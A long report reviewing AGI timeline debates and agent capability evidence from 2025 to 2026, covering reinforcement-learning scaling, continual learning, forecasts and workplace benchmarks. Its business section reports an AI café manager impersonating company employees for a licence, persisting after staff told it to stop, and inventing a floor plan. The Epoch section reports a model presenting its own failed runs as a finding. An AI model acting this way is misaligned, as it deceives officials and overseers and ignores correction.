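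Like Nesov, Ord thought the early gains had been cheap only because companies started with so little reinforcement learning. If it cost 1% as much as pretraining for o1, a tenfold increase for o3 raised the total training cost from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. Once the two stages cost the same, a further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes the total (1 + 10)/2, or 5.5, times larger. A millionfold increase from there would mean replacing each of the 200,000 chips used for Grok 4 with five data centres. Ord thought companies could afford about one more tenfold increase.

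The figure of a million depends heavily on its assumptions. If reinforcement learning needed 1.5 times as many factors of ten instead of twice as many, the figure would be about 32,000. The estimate is also uncertain because OpenAI had removed the numbers from one axis of the o1 charts and most of the evidence came from competition mathematics. But 32,000 would also be unaffordable, so the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were much too high.

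Ord's estimate is best treated as a limit on one training method rather than on progress, since it cannot rule out a better method. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, accepts most of Ord's analysis but notes that every technique AI companies have scaled up has eventually given diminishing returns, and that so far they have always found another. Ord feared that companies might have lost the ability to turn more computation into more intelligence, partly because pretraining had stalled. But OpenAI's pretraining began improving rapidly again within months.

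### The case against training skill by skill

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argued for longer timelines based on the companies' own spending. They were paying for thousands of training environments in which models practised particular skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. Patel reasoned that this practice is a waste of money if models will soon learn on the job, since they could then pick up Excel as a new employee does, but that if they won't soon learn this way, AGI is not close.

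Patel illustrated the problem with a conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. The researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel thought this missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and the next small task would need its own training too. People are valuable because they can learn hundreds of such things without anyone building a training programme for each.

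One objection was that companies need to train only one skill, AI research, because automated researchers could then solve continual learning. Patel found it implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people had failed to solve for most of a century. He also pointed out that companies were teaching their models to make PowerPoint slides, which this plan would give them no reason to do.

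Another objection was that teaching a skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepted this for common tools such as browsers, but not for the company-specific knowledge that much of a day's work requires.

Patel's argument shows that the companies were not counting on human-like learners arriving immediately, but it is weaker evidence about the next five years. A company that expects continual learning in 2029 can still profit in 2026 from selling a model trained to use Excel, and a company unsure of the date has good reason both to work on continual learning and to train models in specific skills. Revenue from models trained to use PowerPoint may also fund research.

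Patel also argued from revenue. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and AI companies' revenue was about four orders of magnitude smaller. Many people attributed this gap to the time businesses take to adopt new technology. Patel replied that businesses hire strangers all the time, and that a true AGI would be easier to take on than a person because it could read a company's files in minutes and would come with a record of good work elsewhere.

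He also acknowledged that his standard for AGI had moved. If someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. He expected that by 2030 companies would have made significant progress on continual learning and would earn hundreds of billions of dollars, but that something else would again turn out to be missing. This is a reasonable lesson from experience, but it makes the forecast hard to test, since fixing the weakness he emphasised most would not show that AGI was near.

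His dates changed little. He expected a first version of continual learning in 2026 and human-level continual learning after another 5 to 10 years, between about 2031 and 2036, a range that includes his June estimate of 2032. He no longer expected one company to pull far ahead, because rivals would imitate an early version and the millionth instance of an AI consultant would learn little that the others had not.

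### Scoring a missing ability

In October 2025, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure how far AI still was from AGI. It defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The total score was based on ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, each worth 10%.

| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
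|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The storage tests measure whether a system can keep information from recent experience, such as an address a user mentioned earlier in the day or a formatting rule it learned that week. Retrieval concerns knowledge the model already has. Both models got 4 of the 6 points for producing ideas and words fluently, but none of the 4 for avoiding made-up facts.

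Hendrycks and colleagues think long contexts hide the gap in storage. They consider the approach inefficient and expect it to fail on work that builds up context over days or weeks. They suggest instead a module, perhaps a LoRA adapter, that continually adjusts weights to absorb experience.

The total rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the two models. At that rate, the remaining 43 points would take about three and a half years, which would put a perfect score in early 2029. However, storage contributed nothing to the rise, so the trend can't be used to predict when the ten points for storage will be gained.

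Equal weighting also means that a model with no long-term storage could score 90%. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, questions whether such a system could count as generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues raise the same problem, saying that the system would have a form of amnesia, and recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead combines scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root, so strength in one area cannot make up for a zero in another. Applied to the ten scores above, a plain geometric mean gives GPT-5 zero. If storage rose from 0 to 1 of its 10 points, the geometric mean would rise to about 49%, while the ordinary total would go from 57% to 58%. A forecaster could therefore call the same small improvement in memory trivial or revolutionary, depending on the formula. Neither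 formula measures how much more work the improvement would let a model do.

### Whether better context management is enough

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argued on his blog Interconnects that Patel was asking for the wrong thing, because models do not need to learn as people do, just as aeroplanes do not need to fly like birds. In his view, a system that could find and use the right text from a person's past work would behave just like one that learned continually.

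On this view, models did badly at Patel's tasks because nobody had given them enough information. Hardly anyone has collected everything relevant to their job in a form a model can read. GPT-5 Pro estimated that all of Lambert's posts came to about 500,000 tokens, which would fit in some existing context windows. Lambert expected much better tools for managing context in 2026 and something that feels like rapid adaptation in 2027.

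Patel replies that much of what people learn at work is hard to put into words. A model with a complete history of a podcast might still miss what a good editor has learned from it, and a summary would lose even more.

In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz considered most of these problems solvable with effort. He argued that if a few rewritten paragraphs can teach a model Patel's style, a file of well-chosen examples could do the same at the start of every session. Programmers can stop Claude Code from undoing an improvement by explaining it in a code comment, as they already do for one another. Mowshowitz added that employers spend years training some employees, while Patel had spent about a hundred hours on his tools. He was inclined to bet on earlier dates than both of Patel's.

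Lambert and Mowshowitz have the better case when a model needs to learn preferences, facts and procedures that people can write down or show in a few examples. Their case is weaker for a skill that takes months of practice, because the model has to work out that skill again from the text each time. Lambert acknowledged that context management might not produce the independence and raw intelligence that company leaders call superintelligence. So a forecaster could accept his argument for Ngo's one-month AGI and still agree with Patel about AGI under the broad definition.

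### Whether the problem is easier than it looks

In August 2025, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Douglas predicted that researchers would solve it "in a satisfying way" during 2026. Transformer reports that these statements led some people to wonder whether Anthropic knew something others did not. It may have, but Amodei did not describe the evidence, and Anthropic benefits when people expect rapid progress.

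Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave a more general reason for optimism in a reply that Mowshowitz quotes. Buterin leaned towards long timelines but thought continual learning was the kind of limitation that holds until someone discovers a trick, as reasoning had been.

Google researchers published two of the most widely discussed attempts to find one. Their Titans design, from December 2024, adds a small memory network to a larger model. The larger model stays frozen, but the memory network continues to learn as it reads. It predicts what information should go with each new piece of text, and the size of its error measures how surprising the text is. In a simplified form that leaves out the carry-over of surprise from earlier text, the update is:

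M_new = (1 − α) × M_old − θ × g

M is the memory network's set of weights, and g is the gradient of its error on the new text. θ controls how strongly the network learns, and α controls how quickly it forgets. The more surprising the text is, the larger the gradient and the more the weights change. The larger model does not change, so its skills are safe from catastrophic forgetting, although the memory network can still forget.

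In November 2025, the researchers extended the idea in a method called Nested Learning, in which different groups of weights change at different speeds. Fast groups can respond to new information at once, while slow groups protect older knowledge by changing only gradually. The design is loosely based on the brain's fast and slow rhythms.

HOPE, a model built in this way, outperformed standard Transformers on several benchmarks. But the researchers tested only versions with 760 million to 1.3 billion parameters, compared with an estimated trillion in Gemini 3 Pro. The tests also measured how well HOPE retained information, not whether it could learn new skills in real work. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, said the method probably just makes a model forget a little less. Liu thinks a human-level learner would also have to gather its own training data and work out for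 itself what problem it was solving. Ali Behrouz, the lead author, doubted the method was enough.

The leading models of late 2026 still largely lack continual learning, so Douglas's prediction looks likely to fail unless "satisfying" means something modest. Deployed products still depend mainly on long contexts, saved notes and occasional retraining. The founders of the startup Engram, interviewed in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, want to go further by training a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights. They aim to match what an employee of several years knows about a company, but have not demonstrated this.

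### Whether anyone can count the missing insights

Patel focused on one missing ability. In mid-2025, two AI safety researchers, Tsvi and Abram Demski, debated whether anyone could know how many abilities were missing. Demski initially gave a 50% to 60% probability that AI would far surpass humans by about 2030. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi asked what could justify that much confidence.

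Tsvi argued that general intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas. Evolution found them through an enormous search, and there is no strong evidence that people have found all or most of them, so a forecaster should spread the probability of its arrival over many decades. In an earlier essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Tsvi explained that some of these ideas depend on others, so researchers cannot find them all at once.

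Current performance did not reassure Tsvi, because language models learn from an immense record of human thought and so can do impressive things with less general intelligence than a person would need. The record also contains mostly finished results, without the false starts and discarded ideas that led to them.

Demski compared AI progress to water rising against a dam. The water had risen from under an inch to several feet, so an overflow seemed plausible. Tsvi replied that the water came from another dam upstream, which was now fully open, meaning that developers had released the value stored in human writing and could not do so again. Demski thought that this flood might break another dam, because even an uncreative model could combine all published ideas about AI and turn them into working code, which would greatly speed up human researchers.

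A participant in an earlier discussion had pointed out that Demski could suggest a fix for each weakness Tsvi named, but should expect others that nobody had named yet. Demski answered that developers can fail any number of times, because when one attempt to improve a model fails, they try something else.

Demski also noted that companies had made two major changes in training, for ChatGPT in late 2022 and for reasoning models in late 2024, or about one every two years. The formula used earlier for missing advances shows how much depends on the number still needed. If suitable advances arrive at random every two years on average, the chances of having enough within five years are:

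| Advances missing | Chance within five years |
|---|---|
| 1 | 92% |
| 2 | 71% |
| 3 | 46% |
| 4 | 24% |
| 5 | 11% |

By the end of the debate, Demski had lowered his estimate to about 30%, which corresponds to between three and four missing advances, although he did not reach it by this calculation. He reasoned that superintelligence by 2030 would require one or two more changes in training to produce AI capable of major innovation, or else larger models that became capable of it before the money for them ran out.

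Tsvi would reject the table's rate as well as its rows. He thought AGI needed insights of a kind most researchers never have, and that AI companies were not working on them. He gave the companies' existing approach less than a 4% chance of leading to AGI by 2030. Demski saw no reason to think AI needed such rare insights, since so much of its progress had come from scaling and steady refinement.

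Neither of them could say how many insights are missing. Giving equal weight to each row of the table gives a probability of 49%, but adding rows for ten or twenty missing insights would quickly lower it. Tsvi showed that a confident short timeline needs evidence about what is missing, not only a rising trend. A probability below 4% needs such evidence too.

### How far timelines moved

Wiblin uses the forecasting site Metaculus to measure the change in opinion. At the start of 2025, its forecasters expected strong AGI in July 2031. By January 2026, they had moved that date back 28 months, to November 2033. Because a year had passed, the expected wait grew by only about 16 months, from 6.5 years to 7.8.

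No one has calculated how much of this came from the memory argument. Wiblin lists several causes and focuses most on the limits of reasoning models. Training on mathematics and code had not made models good at messier tasks, such as organising an event, as people had hoped it would. More than two-thirds of the reasoning models' gains appeared to come from longer thinking, which companies could not keep expanding at the same rate. Ord's analysis suggested that reinforcement learning would also slow. Wiblin treats the lack of continual learning as an older worry that became more prominent because there was little visible progress on it in 2025.

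Forecasters already knew at the start of 2025 that models could not learn on the job, so this fact alone was a reason to lengthen their timelines only if they had expected a solution during the year or had underestimated how much jobs depend on such learning. Patel's essay probably persuaded some people that they had underestimated it.

The *AI 2027* forecasters added one to two years after accounting for AI research becoming harder as researchers use up the easier ideas. This is the only cause for which Wiblin gives a number of years, and it is unrelated to memory, so memory in the narrow sense was probably a minor part of the lengthening. Its share is larger if it includes the failure of trained skills to carry over to new kinds of work, as Patel's December argument does, because a model that generalises poorly has more to learn in every new job.

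## December 2025 to November 2026: what agents came to manage and where they still fail

Programmers changed their minds about agents just after many forecasters had lengthened their timelines. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and in December tens of thousands of people using it through Claude Code reported that agents had become really good. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that users had previously expected an agent to go wrong within the first five minutes. Now they were posting computer games and apps that Claude had built from one short prompt, working on its own for 10 or 20 hours.

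### What changed with Opus 4.5

Karpathy, who had called agents "slop" in October, was among those who changed their minds. Two months later he wrote, "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer", and compared the effect on his profession to a magnitude-9 earthquake.

The two statements conflict less than they seem to. Karpathy forecast that agents able to stand in for an employee were a decade away, whereas in December he was describing programming, where a person can write the instructions and check the result. Coding agents could have become very powerful while a dependable artificial colleague was still years away. The newsletter *Anthropic ships Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that in June 2026 Karpathy considered Claude Fable 5 another step of the same size, particularly for long sessions on very difficult problems.

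More surprisingly, Wiblin claims that agents became useful without any progress he could find on continual learning or the other abilities that sceptics had called essential. He thinks companies simply used more data and computation, focusing heavily on reinforcement learning for code. Errors at each step became rare enough that delegating a well-specified task was quicker than doing it yourself. The ECI had been rising quickly since the first reasoning models, so on this account opinions of agents changed suddenly while their capability kept improving at about the same rate.

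He is right about continual learning in the strict sense, since the models' weights still did not change after release. Models also show little sign of learning from experience by other means. In July 2026, Bogaart and colleagues described EBR-bench, a test in which models repeatedly play a complex board game called Earthborne Rangers. Epoch AI found little evidence that the models improved with practice.

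But Opus 4.5 got much better at working around the problem. Earlier Claude models took careful notes while playing Pokémon but seldom consulted them. Opus 4.5 read its notes, kept track of roughly the last 15 minutes of play and could repeat a route it had written down. Programmers came to rely on this note-taking too. One described having the model write many text files, which the programmer read and corrected before the model continued. With that feedback, the model could write a thousand lines of good code in a day.

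Programming suits this arrangement unusually well because an agent can read the code to see what has been done so far and run it to find many of the mistakes. A podcast editor's sense of what an audience likes isn't recorded in this way. The success of coding agents therefore supports Lambert's view that good context management can replace continual learning in some jobs, but it is weak evidence about the jobs Patel had in mind. Better scaffolds may also explain some of that success, as they may explain some of the other progress in 2025.

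### How small gains in reliability add up

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, errors at different steps are independent, and any error ruins the task. Its chance of completing n steps is:

P = pⁿ

In a hypothetical 100-step task, an agent that gets 98% of its steps right will finish about 13% of the time, and one that gets 99.5% right will finish about 61% of the time.

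| Success per step | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Chance of finishing 500 steps | Steps it can finish half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 13% | under 0.1% | 34 |
| 99% | 37% | 0.7% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 61% | 8% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 61% | 693 |

The last column resembles METR's time horizon but counts steps instead of human working time. Going from 98% to 99.5% cuts the error rate to a quarter and lets an agent manage tasks four times as long. At the recent rate of one doubling every four months, this fourfold increase would take eight months.

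Steady improvement of this kind can quite suddenly make delegating to an agent worthwhile. Suppose a job takes a programmer four hours, briefing the agent and checking its work takes one hour, and the programmer redoes any failed job from scratch. If the agent succeeds 13% of the time, delegating takes the programmer about 4.5 hours on average, which is longer than doing the job alone. If it succeeds 61% of the time, delegating takes about 2.6 hours. Delegating breaks even when the agent gets about 98.6% of its steps right, and a user might go from dismissing agents to depending on them when a new model exceeds that rate.

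Unlike the agents in this model, real agents can recover from some errors, which matters for timelines. An agent that gets 98% of its steps right but catches and repairs three quarters of its mistakes does as well as one that gets 99.5% right and repairs nothing. Learning to notice failure, which is part of executive function, can therefore lengthen the tasks an agent can complete as much as learning to avoid failure.

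The other difference is that some failures are systematic. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on some tasks near its time horizon and always failed on others. If errors were random and independent, its success rate on each of these tasks would be near 50%. Some of the failed tasks presumably include a step that the agent cannot do at all, so greater reliability on the other 99 steps would not help. Wiblin notes that a company can rerun an agent on tasks it sometimes completes, but still needs people for those it never completes.

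### How the Pokémon test ended

Hershey kept running new Claude models on his Pokémon stream with much the same simple scaffold. The four models after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose loops and false notes had started the argument, reached the same point in the story somewhat faster and then got stuck. Opus 4.5 was the first to get past it. It recognised doors, shops and important characters, crossed Mt. Moon without much trouble and noticed sooner when it was repeating itself. The scaffold had changed slightly by then. It helped Claude by marking the spinning floor tiles in one maze as obstacles, but it also gave fewer game-specific instructions.

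Opus 4.5 still made mistakes that a child probably would not. A small tree that the player has to cut down blocks the way into the fourth gym. Claude walked past the tree, circled the gym for about four days and tried to cut through the roof. In an underground maze, it correctly placed its goal to the right, but the only way forward began with two arrow tiles on the left. It visited the spot dozens of times and seemed to detect the tiles on fewer than five of those visits. After hours of searching for an elevator, it mistook a grey wall for one.

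In these cases Claude could identify the object when it was not focused on something else. It had trouble seeing what it did not expect, and it thought it saw what it hoped to find. A wrong assumption in its notes could still delay it for days. It also still pursued one goal at a time, so it left behind an item it would later need to push boulders. This time, however, Claude realised what it had missed and quickly went back.

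About two months after those observations, Opus 4.5 had all eight badges, but it had used about 230,000 steps and was stuck on the boulder puzzles in the last cave. Viewers had repeatedly declared the run hopeless, only for Claude to stumble on the answer after days or weeks, longer than most people would have kept trying.

Cotra reports on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) that Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026 after about 112,000 steps over several months. Opus 4.5 had used more than twice as many steps without finishing. In June, Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of the same game, in about 50 hours, which Cotra thinks is not far from the time a typical ten-year-old would need.

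Cotra also compares computation. A child's brain may perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a leading model perhaps 4 × 10¹¹ per token. Claude would have to process 2,500 tokens a second to match the brain, so Cotra concludes that Claude learned the game more efficiently than a child would. Both figures are rough, and the comparison leaves out pretraining, which included a great deal of text about Pokémon.

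The results fit gradual improvement better than a single breakthrough that had been missing. Over several models, Claude got better at seeing, using notes and escaping loops, until it could finish the game without a new kind of memory. But Fable came from a much larger base model than its predecessors, which may explain why it was so much faster, and the change from Red to FireRed makes the times harder to compare.

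Finishing a famous game also doesn't prove that an agent could manage an unknown one. ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles without instructions, is a better test. Latent Space reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it in September 2026, so working out the rules of an unfamiliar game within one session is no longer an obvious weakness. EBR-bench instead measures whether an agent learns from one attempt to play better on the next.

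### Which forecasts came true early

Pokémon was one of ten tasks, grouped in five pairs, that Cotra made forecasts about in January 2026. Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of managing the easier task in each pair by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance of managing the harder one. In August, Cotra reviewed the forecasts with help from Claude Fable and OpenAI's Sol.

| Task | January forecast | Status on 13 August |
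|---|---|---|
| Play Pokémon or a similar game as well as a typical ten-year-old | 80% | Met |
| Play Slay the Spire 2 as well as a top player with 50 hours' practice | 20% | Not met |
| Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | 80% | Unclear |
| Organise a wedding for 100 guests | 20% | Far from met |
| Make a four-minute film with a coherent plot | 80% | Close |
| Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | 20% | Not met |
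| Make a simple story game, two hours long and of low quality | 80% | Probably met |
| Make a ten-hour adventure game as good as an admired one | 20% | Not met |
| Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | 80% | Met |
| Write a paper fit for a top mathematics or computer science journal | 20% | Ambiguous |

Agents were furthest ahead in mathematics. Several systems got perfect scores at the Olympiad, and agents had settled more than a dozen open research questions. The last forecast is ambiguous only because readers doubted that an agent could explain its results well enough to write the paper. In Slay the Spire 2, a card game, agents with a specialised scaffold won 6 of 10 games at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 games two levels higher.

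Cotra's probabilities implied that about five of the ten tasks would be done by the end of the year, or about three by mid-August at an even pace. The actual number by mid-August was three or four, depending on whether the mathematics paper counts. Cotra estimates that the pace was 30% to 50% faster than expected, based on both the number of tasks completed and a judgement of how far along each task was. Cotra also warns that tasks chosen because they are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI.

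Relative to what each task requires, agents had done least well on the two party-planning tasks. An agent seems able to do each part of planning a birthday party, such as sending invitations or ordering a cake, but Cotra found no documented case of an agent organising one from start to finish. For weddings, Cotra expects poor reliability and judgement to be serious obstacles. People would pay for such a service, so its absence suggests that agents cannot yet provide it.

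### Agents in charge of a business

AI still does poorly at messy tasks, such as organising a wedding or running a business, where goals are unclear and feedback is slow or ambiguous. A business owner has to decide what deserves attention and may wait months to find out whether a decision was good. Wiblin regards these poor results as the best argument for longer timelines. In July 2026, he considered them the only major evidence that year that had moved him in that direction.

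Vending-Bench 2 is the most controlled of the tests he describes. A model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine, with many possible actions and the sole aim of making money. The best models finished with about $1,000 in mid-2025 and about $10,000 a year later. The test's creators estimate that a good human player would make more than $60,000, mainly by bargaining suppliers down to almost nothing and selling only high-margin items, such as family-sized bags of crisps. The models seldom stop to work out what kind of strategy the game rewards. Some recent models also do worse because developers have trained them not to use ruthless business tactics, so a lower score does not always mean less ability.

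The AI Village gives groups of models real projects. Over one to two years, its agents have raised $2,000 for charity, brought 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park, sold $200 worth of merchandise and recruited 39 participants for an experiment. Early on, they forgot what they were doing and needed people to rescue them. They no longer get lost so easily, but they spend too much of their time planning instead of carrying out the plan. The organisers have changed the models, the projects and the technical setup so often that the results don't form a trend.

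Andon Labs put AI in charge of two real businesses, a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. The café's AI manager, Mona, hired two baristas and supervises them over Slack. It also arranged electricity and broadband and applied to the police for permission to put tables outside. In its first two months, the café sold $10,378 worth of coffee and pastries. Its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000.

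Some of Mona's mistakes are careless. It sometimes misses the deadline for ordering food, it bought 120 eggs for a café that had no way to cook them, and it made up the floor plan in its application for outdoor seating. Other mistakes raise questions about whether anyone could leave it unsupervised. To get an alcohol licence, it impersonated an Andon Labs employee. After staff told it to stop, it tried again under a different employee's name.

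The shop's manager, Luna, runs on Claude and handles daily operations reasonably well, apart from some trouble with scheduling. It also ordered too many toilet seats for the bathroom and put the extras on sale. In about three months the shop's balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000, mostly because of rent. Luna did almost no long-term planning.

Both places were open and serving customers, which would have been hard to imagine with the agents of early 2025 in charge. The losses are weaker evidence of bad management than they seem, because new shops and cafés often lose money at first and most eventually close. Andon Labs would need to compare the AI with human managers running similar businesses, with the same starting money, to tell how much of the loss was the AI's fault.

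### Office work and research

Tests of office work allow closer comparisons with people. OpenAI's GDPval consists of specific, well-defined computer tasks from 44 occupations, designed by people with long experience in those occupations. When it came out in September 2025, the best models beat the human professionals about 40% of the time. By July 2026, according to Wiblin, graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. The later graders were AI models rather than people, but less than a year earlier, AI graders had also preferred the human work.

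Models do considerably worse on similar tasks they have not had a chance to see. Mercor, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, compared scores on the public GDPval tasks with scores on its own extension of them.

| Model | Public tasks | Mercor's extension | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 points |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 points |
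| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 points |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 points |

Fable 5 has the lowest score on the public tasks and the highest on the extension. The other models may have had more training on work resembling the public set. Mercor's tasks may also be harder, but that would lower every score and would not explain why Fable 5 moved from last to first.

Scores fall further on longer assignments. AA-Briefcase, which appeared in mid-2026, gives a model a month's worth of work in a field such as product management. The model has to sort through thousands of disorganised files and balance the demands of different people. Fable 5 met every requirement in only about 3% of the tasks. However, all-or-nothing scoring can hide a lot of competence. A model that met each of a task's 20 separate requirements 84% of the time would complete the whole task about 3% of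 the time.

The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects from fields including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the AI's work and consider it at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent passed 2.5% of projects when the test came out, and that Fable 5 passed 15.8% in July 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 was second with 8.3%. The newer models also had stronger scaffolds, so the sixfold rise does not come from training alone.

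In *We tried to automate Epoch*, which Epoch AI published in October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks based on its employees' work, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research. They graded the results by the standards Epoch AI applies to staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. In a smaller trial at Epoch AI the previous February, agents had failed every task.

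Even with a score of 65%, a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. The models did best when the task was clearly defined, as in coding, and worst when they had to use judgement or infer a style from examples. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of answers that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too cluttered to read, although it had many examples of Epoch's charts to follow.

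The same thing happened in July, when researchers had agents take on whole AI research projects. The researchers rejected both resulting papers. The agents could do the engineering, but they misjudged what was worth publishing, were bad at backing out of dead ends, lost track of their resources and drifted from their instructions. Claude showed several of the same faults when it played Pokémon.

Anthropic's internal results look better, partly because of how the company chose the cases. Wiblin reports that Claude Mythos suggested a better direction in 64% of the cases that researchers picked because they had taken a wrong one, and in 20% of the cases where they thought they had chosen well. The judges were AI models, although they could see how each project had turned out.

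Epoch repeated its test in November with six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two leaders on the ECI. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard for an employee. That same month, Mollick (2026) judged Fable 5.2 to be "almost" AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defining AGI as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks they do with a computer. This definition leaves out most whole jobs, so the two findings are compatible. Mollick also observed that the remaining gaps are no longer simple errors and are harder to describe.

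### Ordinary training or narrow training

One reading of the year is that ordinary training is gradually reducing agents' weaknesses. Agents had trouble with loops, notes and vision in early 2025, and all three improved from one model to the next. Scores also rose on most of the messy tests that can be compared over time. The best vending-machine profits grew tenfold in a year. Anthropic reports that Claude now succeeds at about 75% of its harder, open-ended programming tasks, up from 10% nine months earlier. If this reading is right, today's agents that fail at running cafés are like the coding agents of early 2025, and more of the same training will make them useful.

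The alternative is that RLVR mainly improves work that a program can check, and little of the gain carries over to other work. Coding fits this well, since it gives plentiful feedback and companies have put more effort into it than into any other skill. Bogaart and colleagues describe a coding test in which an AI worked on one task for 19 days without human help. Latent Space, after extensive use of GPT-6 Astra, called it a fully capable AI engineer. But Luna and the models in Vending-Bench 2 do worst at strategy, where feedback is slowest. If so, AI could become superhuman at programming and still be unable to run a small shop.

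Spillover is only one possible cause of the rising scores on messy tests. Better pretraining may have improved judgement directly, and scaffolds also improved. Developers may also have trained their models on tasks much like those in the tests, in which case the gains might not extend to other jobs. Fable 5's small drop on Mercor's extension suggests that a larger base model helps skills carry over, but this evidence comes from only one model.

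The boundary between the two kinds of work can also move. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes a test in which an agent receives a request at a small simulated company with inboxes, spreadsheets and customer records. A program checks only whether the agent left the company's data in the right state, regardless of what the agent says. On human resources tasks, the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded 43.33% of the time. A developer could use such simulations for RLVR, training agents directly on fairly messy office work. OpenAI already reports steady gains at operating ordinary software. GPT-6 Astra completed 72.6% of one set of tasks at about 40 minutes each, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. But someone has to build each simulation, and Patel considered this kind of skill-by-skill training a sign that AGI was not close. A simulation can also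 reward the wrong thing, as Vending-Bench 2 does when the best strategy is to get stock almost for free.

The first reading is better supported for slips, loops and poor use of notes, because those faults have diminished without any publicly known breakthrough. There is much less evidence for it on strategic judgement, and none yet on learning from repeated experience, where EBR-bench found almost no progress to extrapolate. To measure spillover properly, a company could train copies of one base model with different amounts of RLVR on code and mathematics only, then test them all on messy work with the same scaffold. In July, Wiblin knew of no published experiment that settled the question, though the leading companies may have run their own.

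The time AI needs to reach longer messy jobs depends heavily on how much progress on clean tasks carries over to messy ones. Suppose AI needs to handle messy jobs 32 times as long as it can now, which is five doublings, and its time horizon on clean tasks keeps doubling every four months. If each doubling on clean tasks brings a full doubling on messy ones, the wait is 20 months. If it brings half a doubling, the wait is 40 months, and if it brings a fifth, more than eight years.

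### Whether the gap is closing

These tests have no common scale, so they can't show whether agents' performance on messy work is catching up with their performance on clean work. Vending-Bench 2 shows how much the choice of scale can matter. Its best result rose from about $1,000 to $10,000 in a year, while a good human player would make an estimated $60,000. Two results are too few to tell whether profits are growing by a constant factor or a constant amount. Models will match a good human player in about nine months if profits keep growing tenfold each year, but it will take more than five and a half years if they keep growing by $9,000 a year.

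Clean tests have the opposite problem. Leading models reached the top of METR's original task set by mid-2026 and have nearly exhausted several other benchmarks. Once scores on a clean test can hardly rise, scores on a messy test will appear to catch up even if the underlying difference in ability is growing. Epoch's employee test has a related bias. The researchers removed a basic charting task after Fable 5.1 began to produce acceptable charts most of the time, and dropping tasks that AI has mastered keeps the average score down.

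Epoch's test nevertheless comes closest to a fair comparison, because the same people grade well-defined and open-ended tasks by the standards of one workplace. Repeating it over several generations of models, with the original tasks kept in, would show which kind of task agents improve at faster. If they improve equally fast at both, they will remain better at well-defined tasks but could still become good enough at open-ended ones to run the café.

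## 2026: larger base models and the dispute over one-off gains

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, part of a new class of models above Opus, previously the company's largest. On the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index, it represented about six months of progress in three months. It also cost users about five times as much as Opus, which suggests that its base model was much larger.

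If model size explains the gain, the gain should be a one-off, because a company that multiplied the size of its models every few months would soon run out of money and chips. Anthropic made six months of progress in three months, which put it three months ahead of its old trend. A one-off gain would therefore bring every later milestone forward by three months, while a lasting doubling of the pace would halve the remaining wait.

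One model could not settle the question, because its score might have been a fluke or Anthropic might just have been catching up with its rivals. By November, there was more evidence from several newer models, but people still disagreed about what it meant.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

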